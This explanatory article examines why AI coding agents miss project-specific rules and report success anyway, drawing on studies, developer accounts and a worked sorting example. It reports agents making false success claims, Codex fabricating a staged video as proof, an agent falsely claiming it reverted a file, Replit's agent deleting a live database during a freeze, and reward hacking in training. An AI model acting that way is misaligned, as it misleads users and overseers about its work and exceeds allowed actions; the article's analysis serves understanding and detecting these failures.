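# AI coding assistants that miss project-specific requirements and report success anyway

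## How coding agents work and what their reports are based on

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model to write and change software. Early ones completed a line of code or answered questions in a chat window. Many newer ones are coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until the model ends it. The agent then sends the user a work report, a message about what it did and what now works. Sometimes the code runs but breaks a rule specific to the project, and the agent still reports the job as finished.

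Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe such a case from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The agent was asked to write a database migration, a change to how a database is laid out. Every table, whether new, rebuilt or recovered, had to end up with the same indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches). The agent wrote the code, two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a key made up of several columns, the function returned before it reached the lines that create indexes, so any missing indexes on that table would not be added. The agent had made the edit and the tests had passed, but neither covered that kind of table.

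### The loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's documentation for its own agent, Claude Code, describes nearly the same cycle:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions for the model, a list of the tools the model may use, some facts about the working environment and the user's request.
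2. The model reads the prompt and generates text. This text is either a request for a tool (search for a word, open a file, edit it, run a command) or a message to the user.
3. If the model requested a tool, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again, now a little longer.
4. The cycle repeats until the model generates a message with no tool request in it. The harness shows that message to the user, and the loop ends.

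Anthropic's worked example starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth pass it requests no tool and writes that it has fixed the bug and that the three tests now pass. This order of work is sensible, but the loop does not enforce it, so a model that skipped the second test run could have ended the session with the same report.

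The model decides when to stop. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, illustrates this with Ark, a small agent built for teaching and research whose main loop is 18 lines of Python. The loop ends successfully when the model requests an action named "finish", and with an error if the model uses up its allowed rounds. Ark checks the patch (the list of proposed edits) before finishing and can send the model back for another round, but whether the patch does what the user wanted is still left to the model. The definition of a coding agent in *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects use these tools, also has the agent notify the user when it "believes" the task is complete.

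According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code stops working on an ordinary request when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context, and the user then checks the work by hand. An optional command, /goal, adds a second model that tests a condition set by the user each time Claude tries to stop. Codex also has a Goal mode, but OpenAI's documentation describes Codex itself using the goal text to decide whether it has finished.

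### What the report is made from

The model generates its work report the same way as the rest of its output, by reading the prompt and producing tokens (short pieces of text) one after another. Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". When the model produces a message like this, the harness ends the turn and displays the message without opening the file or checking the claim against the transcript, the full record of messages, commands and tool results in the session.

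The model still usually has the evidence it needs to write a true report, because all or most of the transcript is in its prompt. In a separate sample of 435 SWE-chat work reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162, about 37%, and identified none in the other 273. This result seems roughly what one should expect when a system has the facts available but no mechanism forces it to stick to them.

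Developers do ask for accurate reports. The instructions that Ark sends to its model include the line "Do not claim that the patch was applied", which presumably helps, but the model may not follow it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found an extreme case of inaccurate reporting among agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps. AppWorld agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, so their reports gave no information about whether the task was done. The models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the result is no guide to current rates.

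The evidence in the prompt can also be weaker than it looks. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker but filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The agent saw only that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages.

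Reports from long sessions have even less evidence behind them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt nears that limit, Claude Code replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A rule from the user's first message can therefore disappear from the prompt before the agent finishes the work. Claude Code can also give part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own loop. The subagent returns only its final response, and the main agent then relies on that response for its own report.

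### Requirements that belong to one project

A project-specific requirement is a rule that code must follow in a particular project or business and that nobody could infer from common programming practice. It is a business rule if it comes from how an organisation works. For example, a shop might let its staff issue refunds but require a manager's approval for refunds above $500. A programmer who didn't know about the limit could write an otherwise good refund function that breaks it. How likely an agent is to make the same mistake depends a good deal on where the rule is written down.

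If the user states a project-specific requirement in the request, it is in the prompt from the start. If the code then breaks that requirement, the agent has misread it, lost track of it or implemented it incorrectly. The database migration was a failure of this kind.

The rule may be written elsewhere in the project: in documentation, a test, the existing refund code, or an instruction file. An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that lists the project's rules for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex both put the instruction file into the prompt at the start of a session, while existing code reaches the model only when the agent opens the file that contains it. If the $500 limit is only in approvals.py and the agent never opens that file, the model won't see the limit.

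The rule may also be unwritten. If everyone in the office knows about the $500 refund limit but nobody has written it down, the agent can't find it by searching and has to ask or guess. Bolin notes that an agent may end its turn with a follow-up question. But a refund function with no limit looks complete, so the agent may have no reason to ask. In *Loop engineering*, Anthropic advises teams to write down what good work looks like to them so that the agent can check for it.

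Breaking the rule tends to produce no error message, wherever it is written. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of tasks in business software. A misspelled field name caused an error, which the agent could read and correct. The software also rejected plainly invalid entries, but it could accept an order that broke company policy. The agents almost always reported success, including when they had failed.

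### How the models learn to write code

Developers train the models inside these agents in stages, and each stage teaches from a different kind of evidence.

In pretraining, the model learns from existing text and code by repeatedly predicting the next token. Each error adjusts its internal numbers so that the right token becomes slightly more likely next time. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a coding model whose continued pretraining used GitHub code in 370 programming languages. This included about 600 billion tokens arranged as whole projects so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. A model mostly learns what many projects have in common from such material. Its training data will include many refund functions, but it won't include one shop's $500 refund limit unless somebody published it.

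In a later stage of training, the model learns from human ratings. People compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) traces this method to work by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. One of the techniques in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A model can also do the rating, as when the Qwen team had one rank candidate answers on a checklist that included factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. A person or model that rates an answer without running the code can judge the code only from the text of the answer.

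Reinforcement learning on checkable results replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a task, the program tests the result, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the first model behind its cloud version of Codex, in this general way on real coding tasks, partly so that its code would match human preferences and partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. The Qwen team built about 800,000 checkable tasks, many by adding a bug to a working project and keeping the task only if the existing tests failed with the bug and passed once it was removed. In the software engineering part of the team's training, the reward depended on completing the task, with penalties for running out of turns and for badly formed tool requests. None of these rewards or penalties depended on whether the model's closing message was accurate,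 though whether such training encourages false claims is a separate question.

Tests also reward only behavior that somebody wrote a test for. If no test tries a $600 refund without a manager's approval, code that ignores the limit gets the same score as code that enforces it. A model can also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Some of the Qwen agents clearly did this when they learned to reconnect the project to GitHub and download the real fix. The team then blocked the commands involved.

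### Bad code and false reports

Whether the code is right and whether the report is true are two different questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur.

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is right** | In Anthropic's worked example, the agent fixes the bug in auth.ts and reports that the three tests pass. They do. | An agent creates and commits four to-do files, then reports that the number of pending items rose from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10. |
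| **The code is wrong** | A plugin hangs when the real program starts. The report mentions only a successful test with a stand-in client and adds that real startup is still unchecked. | The database migration skips some tables that need indexes. The report announces that all tasks are complete. |

The table slightly simplifies the to-do case, which comes from Yang and colleagues. The four files were fine, but the wrong total had also got into a project status file. The plugin case is partly hypothetical. The plugin did hang, but the agent's actual report assured the user that it should start normally, based on a 19-millisecond test with the stand-in. The careful wording in the table follows the report that Yang and colleagues suggest the agent should have written. The code is the same in both versions, so changing the report is enough to move the case from one column to the other.

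Most of the trouble comes from the bottom right cell, where the usual fault is a false success claim. This is a statement in a work report that something is done, tested or working when the agent's own records or the code's behaviour show otherwise. The to-do total is also a false statement, but about a quantity. Users who read "real startup is still unchecked" know what to do next, but they may well do nothing if they read "all tasks complete".

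Some evidence suggests that agents' reporting varies separately from the quality of their work. Advani sorted 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents built on eight 2025 and 2026 models handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. The agents failed to complete the task in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures the agent claimed success, in 753 it admitted that it could not finish or handed the task over, and the other 361 were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended in a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These were not coding tasks, and the models did not all fail at the same things. But the comparison includes only failures, so such a large difference is hard to explain by the quality of the work alone.

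Calling a report "false" here means that it doesn't match the facts, and implies nothing about intent. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around and handle objects, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. The model might have misjudged the situation, or it might have used the report as its default way to end the episode, and it was impossible to tell which from the agents' behaviour. The same uncertainty applies when a coding agent reports "All tasks complete" after two passing tests. Showing that a model meant to mislead would require evidence other than the mismatch itself.

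## What developers report

Several developers have published accounts of finding that work an agent had reported as finished was incomplete or wrong. In most of these cases, the developer had evidence beyond the agent's claim, such as a success count or passing tests, but that evidence was weak or even fake.

### Success counts and passing tests

Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, describes problems that came up while building with Claude Code. Leth's website has a small feature that notifies search engines when a page changes. It displayed the number of pages it had submitted, but that number was a count of attempts, and the receiving service was rejecting all of them. Leth found out only while looking for something else. In the same week, a control for clearing stored copies of pages reported success for page names that matched nothing on the site, because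 it checked only that it had issued the instruction. According to notes from that quarter, three features shipped with this kind of defect.

In these cases the false message came from the finished software, not the agent's work report. This is arguably worse, because a user reads a work report once, while a faulty counter repeats its mistake every time it runs. Leth wanted "submitted" to mean that the service had accepted the page, but the code counted pages sent.

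Passing tests misled Leth on another project, a food journal. A new safety check made one operation 22 times slower, but the tests checked whether results were correct, not how long they took. The slowdown was discovered only because one test happened to have a time limit.

In *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, Hinshelwood (2026) describes how his agent reported every task complete when half of the tests were missing. He doesn't much mind whether people call this a lie. He thinks the engineering problem was that only the agent that did the work was asked whether it was done. Comparing the list of planned tests with the files would have revealed the missing tests.

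In coderbyheart's *Do not expect an LLM to think*, the tests existed and passed, so comparing files would not have helped. The developer was working on a system that billed each project separately, with a minimum charge of $2.00 a month. The new requirement was to send one invoice to each organisation, which could own several projects. The developer asked an unnamed language model to add organisations to the code, using the existing tests as a guide. The model wrote new modules and tests with good coverage, and all the tests passed. But the new code applied the $2.00 minimum to each project before adding up the charges, when it should have applied the minimum to the invoice as a whole.

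The first row below is coderbyheart's own example. The other two apply the same arithmetic to made-up figures.

| Monthly usage of each project | Minimum applied to each project (the model's code) | Minimum applied to the invoice (the business rule) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10, $0.10, $0.10 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| $5.00, $7.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| $0.10, $7.00 | $9.00 | $7.10 |

The model's tests resembled the second row, with two projects that were both above the minimum. The two calculations always agree on such data, so no number of these tests could have caught the error. Adding one project below the minimum would have exposed it. The developer found it by running real customer data through both the old and new code, and had to repair the new billing logic four times. By coderbyheart's estimate, the model saved about two hours of writing but added several times that in debugging and rework.

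The model had access to the $2.00 rule in the existing code, but nobody had written down that the rule applied to invoices rather than projects. Under the old system every project had its own invoice, so nobody had needed to distinguish the two.

Jamie Twiss argued in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2026 that coding assistants were moving from obvious failures, such as crashes, to silent ones. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Twiss tested several versions of ChatGPT on an impossible task, repairing a program that referred to a column missing from its data. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks for it, which is about the best an assistant can do with such a request. Twiss complained that newer assistants write code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. A small test on one task is weak evidence of a general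 trend, but it illustrates how an assistant can remove an error message without fixing the error.

### Invented evidence

Leth advises asking the agent for evidence instead of a conclusion. Luu did this in 2025 and the agent made up the evidence, as described in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*.

Luu was looking for the commit (a saved set of changes) that had introduced a bug in a user interface. The agent was Codex, running on what Luu thinks was GPT-5.0 or 5.1. Luu asked it to bisect the commits between two dates, which means testing one near the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the culprit, and repeating. It went roughly like this:

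1. Codex named a commit from after the end of the date range, which couldn't be right. Once or twice more it named a commit that was obviously wrong.
2. It then named a plausible one. Luu asked it to prove or disprove the theory, and Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the result.
3. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full development setup. Codex replied that it lacked the permissions, which was false, and offered a video from a browser controlled by test code.
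4. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it.

The video was convincing, but something about it felt off, so Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand before and after the commit. Codex had fabricated the video by building an artificial browser environment in which the bug would seem to appear at the right moment.

Luu found this out only after several rounds of doubt and a manual test. Most users would probably have stopped at the video or earlier. Luu's requests may also have made things worse, because each one asked for a more persuasive demonstration of a wrong claim, and the agent could produce that more easily than it could find the real commit. This is a guess that the account alone can't confirm.

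A false claim can also be much easier to expose. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a complaint that a user of Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted on GitHub about a session on September 30, 2025. The user wanted a patch for a live web service and told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent said it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent had also added a library without checking that it worked on the service's platform, which crashed the live system until the user did an emergency rollback. The user could have disproved the claim about the file with a single command, but still reported losing several hours to the agent's mistakes as a whole.

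### Incidents collected from GitHub

A careful account can show that an agent did something at least once, what the false report looked like, and why the developer believed it, but not how often this happens. Developers have little reason to write about a session in which the agent reported its work correctly, so most published stories are about failures. On the other hand, developers can't write about false reports they never discover, and Leth nearly missed one.

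To get beyond single stories, Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and requests) from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to pick out 789 issues that appeared to describe safety failures during ordinary use. Human reviewers confirmed 547 of these and labelled each with one or more types of failure. Two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author on trial sets of 30 and 39 issues, so the labels seem fairly dependable.

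Three of the labels concern what the agent told the user:

| Label | What it covers | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A claim to have done or investigated something, with no evidence that the agent did so | 86 (15.7%) | An agent repeatedly reports restoring a configuration file that it never restored. |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a fake log | 53 (9.7%) | After causing a crash, an agent presents an invented history of commits that deflects the blame. |
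| False assurance | A flawed or unverified solution presented with great confidence | 50 (9.1%) | An agent calls code ready for production when it contains 16 serious security holes. |

Luu's staged video would fall under fabrication, and Hinshelwood's missing tests probably under deception. The category names are harsher than their definitions, which cover observable output, not intent.

The most common label was the violation of an explicit instruction or constraint, with 221 incidents (40.4%). Al Hasan and Biswas also mention a well-known such case from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

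These percentages are shares of confirmed complaints, not failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went by without a complaint. An incident can carry several labels, so the three rows above can't simply be added together. Quieter failures are also underrepresented because the reviewers excluded functional bugs that had no operational impact. A list that comes out in the wrong order, for example, might not have qualified. Estimating how common false reports are requires a sample of ordinary sessions, such as the SWE-chat sessions that Yang and colleagues examined.

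The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 incidents in the collection as high or critical in severity. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset of just 35 megabytes. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the prices, and it chose a database that cost $375 a month without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

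### Developers who get good results

Despite the fake video, Luu went on to use agents much more. Luu built a pipeline at work in which agents turn customer support tickets into proposed fixes. A person reviews each fix, and the pipeline has so far produced no known false positives. Luu is also comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed if it has had enough randomised testing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and checks whether the software misbehaves on any of them. Luu learned to rely on such testing at Centaur, a chip company that by Luu's account shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

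These results depend on much human direction. Luu thinks models write poor tests by default, and as of June 2026 the randomised testers they wrote still missed basic things unless a person told the models what to vary. When agents report a bug, Luu has other agents check it independently and still asks for a video or something similar if a human will review it. One agent can inspect the code that produced the video while another watches the video, which is presumably how one would catch a staged video like the one from 2025.

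The type of project seems to matter too. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes an unnamed senior engineer who was at first delighted with Claude Code but went back to writing most code by hand after features built with it had twice crashed the company's product. Readers reported mixed experiences in their replies. One had enjoyed building a new project with Claude Code but had to redo most of the work after using it on complex software for reinsurance contracts, where the largest change worked for the one case at hand and broke all the others. Another, who worked mostly on new projects, had seen no such trouble and described having Codex review Claude's code and having models do the testing as well. A third attributed their success to settling the design with customers and colleagues first, and to giving the model unit tests (small tests of single functions) to check its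 work against.

New projects probably go better in part because they contain few rules for the agent to miss, whereas an old reinsurance system has years of them. A developer working alone on a new project also often decides what the requirements are. One of Newport's readers had built a personal timer app, and an app's owner is the person best placed to notice when it does the wrong thing. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), Simon Willison, who founded the open-source project Datasette, told Business Insider that AI tools had made the work "a lot more fulfilling". Willison has no manager and can take on ambitious projects without a team.

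Even coderbyheart, after the billing episode, recommends language models for work that follows an established pattern. If a project already has 25 web routes built the same way, a model can add another, and the developer can see at a glance whether it is right. However, some of the developers who report good results may have bugs they haven't found yet, because a new project with few users has few people who would notice a mistake.

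### Surveys of trust

Surveys cover far more developers than any set of stories, but they record opinions. The largest recent one, by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026), received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". The most common answer, at 48.0%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks. A further 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The remaining 0.5% weren't sure or didn't use AI.

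Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. That comparison is shaky. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it. In 2026, a developer who distrusts the tools and checks everything could truthfully have chosen the answer about easy verification. Some of the rise may be real, but much of it could come from the new answers. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, the respondents were also volunteers, whom the site recruited through its own pages, blog and mailing list between June 23 and August 5.

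The condition in the most popular answer is hard to meet, because the failures in this section were mostly ones that the developer could not easily verify or did not think to check. Developers seem to know where the relevant information is. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), project goals and requirements ranked first among sources of trusted context at 85%, ahead of code and documentation at 73%.

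Other surveys suggest that developers work faster with AI but also have extra correcting to do. Atlassian, which makes project management software, surveyed 1,155 developers in 2026. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 87% said that AI helped them deliver faster, and 65% spent time correcting AI output that did not match the original aim. The 65% figure is the most relevant to missed requirements, although the aim could have been anything from a business rule to a matter of taste. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collected 28,945 responses for its 2026 survey. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, while 58% of developers needed more time to review AI output. Developers with more experience were more likely to give their agents project context, specifications and ways to check the work.

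None of these figures measures how often a work report is false. Perhaps the closest is a Sonar survey, published in January 2026, of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 61% said AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in the 61% figure being high. Only 48% said they always check AI output before committing it. Leth admits to still skimming reports, usually late in a session that has been going well.

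## A custom sorting rule, worked by hand

Finding the billing error that coderbyheart described took real customer data. A sorting rule can go wrong in much the same way, and it is small enough to check on paper. The example below is constructed. The repair shop does not exist, and no model wrote either version of the code.

### The rule and the jobs

The shop keeps its repair jobs in a list, with a project-specific requirement for the order:

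1. Urgent jobs come first, then Open ones, then Parked ones.
2. Within a status, the earliest due date comes first. Jobs with no due date come before all the dated ones, because somebody still has to phone the customer and agree on a date.
3. If two jobs have the same status and due date, the lower job number comes first, so J-9 comes before J-10.

There are six jobs:

| Job | Status | Due date |
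|---|---|---|
| J-10 | Open | 5 May |
| J-9 | Open | 5 May |
| J-3 | Parked | none |
| J-7 | Urgent | 8 May |
| J-12 | Open | none |
| J-4 | Urgent | 6 May |

The two urgent jobs come first, with J-4 before J-7 because J-4 is due two days earlier. The three open jobs come next. J-12 is first among them because it has no date. J-9 and J-10 have the same date, so J-9 goes first because its job number is lower. J-3 is the only parked job and comes last. The right order is therefore J-4, J-7, J-12, J-9, J-10, J-3.

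Now suppose the request says only "sort the jobs by status, due date and job number". A programmer who had never visited the shop might reasonably write this in Python:

```python
def usual_key(job):
    return (
        job["status"],            # alphabetical
        job["due"] or date.max,   # no date: treat as far in the future
        job["id"],                # compare as text
    )

sorted(jobs, key=usual_key)
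# J-10, J-9, J-12, J-3, J-4, J-7
```

The function gives each job a key made of three values. Python compares two jobs by the first value and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. Each value follows a common default, and each default breaks one clause of the shop's rule:

- **Status.** Python puts text in alphabetical order, which gives Open, Parked, Urgent. The urgent jobs end up at the bottom.
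- **Due date.** `date.max` is the latest date that Python can represent, so J-12 falls behind the open jobs that have dates.
- **Job number.** Python compares "J-10" and "J-9" one character at a time. The first two characters match, and the third is "1" in one and "9" in the other. Since "1" comes before "9", J-10 comes before J-9.

Code that follows the shop's rule is hardly any longer:

```python
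RANK = {"Urgent": 0, "Open": 1, "Parked": 2}

def shop_key(job):
    return (
        RANK[job["status"]],      # the shop's own order
        job["due"] or date.min,   # no date: treat as far in the past
        int(job["id"][2:]),       # drop "J-" and compare as a number
    )

sorted(jobs, key=shop_key)
# J-4, J-7, J-12, J-9, J-10, J-3
```

An agent could also get some clauses right and others wrong:

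| Clauses that follow the common default | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| None | J-4, J-7, J-12, J-9, J-10, J-3 |
| Status only | J-12, J-9, J-10, J-3, J-4, J-7 |
| Due date only | J-4, J-7, J-9, J-10, J-12, J-3 |
| Job number only | J-4, J-7, J-12, J-10, J-9, J-3 |
| All three | J-10, J-9, J-12, J-3, J-4, J-7 |

The staff would probably notice on the first day that urgent jobs were at the bottom, but they could easily overlook J-10 listed above J-9. That mistake also doesn't appear until the shop opens its tenth job, because 1 to 9 sort the same way as text and as numbers. A test would need the right mixture of jobs to catch all three faults.

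Both versions run without an error message, and an agent could truthfully report of either one that "the jobs are now sorted by status, due date and job number". Reporting that the list follows the shop's rule would be a false success claim for the first version. But even the true report would leave the first version's user with the wrong list and no warning.

### Filling in what the request leaves out

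Current models can easily implement a fully stated sorting rule. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) includes 80 programming problems, a quarter of them in a tier called "Extra-Hard", and the best of the models tested solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are already a little old. Sorting by three keys is presumably easier than most of those problems.

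When the request leaves out part of the rule, the model still has to fill it in, because a sort has to put undated jobs somewhere. The model is likely to sort a text field alphabetically, because it learned from a lot of code in which programmers did that to avoid extra work. The word "Urgent" is a strong hint, though, and a good model may well guess that those jobs belong at the top. Nothing in the request hints at where undated jobs go, and database defaults differ. In ascending order, PostgreSQL puts missing values last and MySQL puts them first.

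Asking a model the same vague request several times may not reveal the gap, because its answers can all agree and still be wrong. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, along with versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For each task they had the model write ten programs, ran them all on the same inputs, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. On 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong, compared with about 10% of the original tasks.

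One of the original tasks is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. The model is hard to blame, since the task description doesn't mention whole numbers. But the example shows that a model's consistency is weak evidence that it has understood the request. If it gave ten identical answers about the repair shop, it could be applying the same default each time.

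Clarifying questions helped, but only when something prompted the system to ask them. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that asked a question whenever its sample programs gave different answers. A second model, which had the intended solution, played the user. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% on the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, the programs all gave the same wrong answer from the start, so the system never asked. A newer benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (2026), tests whether agents running on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can clarify a client's incomplete requirements before building the software. It scores the clarification separately from the finished code.

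Giving examples may be an easier remedy. When descriptions omitted requirements, Claude's success rate on a single attempt fell from about 80% to 39% on MBPP. On HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python tasks, vague descriptions lowered it only from 93% to 88%. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller drop to the sample inputs and outputs in the HumanEval descriptions, which partly make up for the missing words. Different people wrote the two sets of vague descriptions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the shop's owner might get a better result by pasting the six jobs into the request in the right order.

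*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap, along with a mistake peculiar to sorting. It analysed prompts that 80 students, who had each taken one programming course, wrote in early 2023 for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. The researchers listed the pieces of information each task required and checked which ones the students had included. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every piece, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

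In two of the tasks, some prompts failed even though all the information was there. Both tasks asked for one item from each record, sorted by a different item in the same record. The model repeatedly threw away the item it needed for sorting and then tried to sort. Translated to the repair shop, a request for job numbers in order of due date would produce something like this:

```python
ids = [job["id"] for job in jobs]   # the due dates are gone
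ids.sort()                          # so this sorts by job number
# J-10, J-12, J-3, J-4, J-7, J-9
```

Lucchetti and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that the model had seen few examples of sorting after discarding the key, because human programmers rarely do things in that order. This fits with what the model tended to write next, a plain call to `sort`.

### When the request is clear but unusual

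A model can also follow convention when the request differs from it. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen3-Coder on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. Each model had one attempt per task, and all six failed on 114 tasks. The paper found that models had mistaken 45 of those 114 for a different type of problem.

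For example, one task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the familiar bracket-balancing exercise. They kept a stack of open brackets, removed one at each closing bracket, and answered yes as soon as they detected any nesting. Code like this would presumably accept "[[]", which has two opening brackets but only one closing bracket.

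A stronger model may be more prone to this. Claude did better than Llama on three of the benchmarks, but on the fourth, a set of 148 hard tasks, Llama solved 47 and Claude 39. Sharifloo and colleagues looked at tasks that only Llama had solved and found that it had often taken the prompt literally. One prompt asked for code that goes through all the addresses in a computer network. Claude skipped the two that are reserved for special purposes, which is the normal convention in Python, and failed the test. Many programmers would have preferred Claude's code, but a project-specific requirement often looks like an oversight to someone who follows the normal convention. Some of the 148 tasks were also so ambiguous that failing them is weak evidence about a model's ability.

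Experiments that change only one convention isolate the effect better, because the task stays roughly as difficult. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. They told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 about the change, then asked them to write ThonPy programs and predict what ThonPy programs would do. They also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. Across ThonPy and ten other altered tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, the models did consistently worse than under the usual conventions. In arithmetic, the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity matters and not just distance from base 10.

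In the same year, *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reported a similar result for Python programs that begin by swapping the names of two built-in functions, `len` and `print`. Models tended to continue the programs as if the names had not been swapped, and larger models were sometimes worse.

All these models are long out of date. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent and more careful version in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave each model a short program in a simplified form of C, along with formal rules defining what each symbol does, and asked for the variables' final values. In one condition they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtract and < meant greater than. In another they replaced the symbols with letters from an ancient Caucasian script, which had no familiar meaning to interfere.

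| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

o3-mini did about twice as well with strange symbols as with familiar ones that had new meanings (the last two columns). Both tests required it to apply new rules, so most of its trouble with the familiar symbols must have come from applying their usual meanings. The gap was smaller when the rules were written in a different notation, with 63% accuracy for familiar symbols and 95% for strange ones. Gemini had no such gap, so a good enough model can avoid this mistake in a short program. In computer-generated programs of about 800 lines, however, its accuracy fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 26% with the swapped ones.

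These tests measured how well models predict what code does, which an agent can usually find out by running the code. They probably overstate the problem for a three-line sorting rule, but they suggest that a model may state an unusual rule correctly and then stop following it during a long task.

A related test found errors that look a little like false reports of success. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave models language rules under which some programs were invalid. One open model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, made 822 errors, and in 695 of them it predicted that an invalid program would run.

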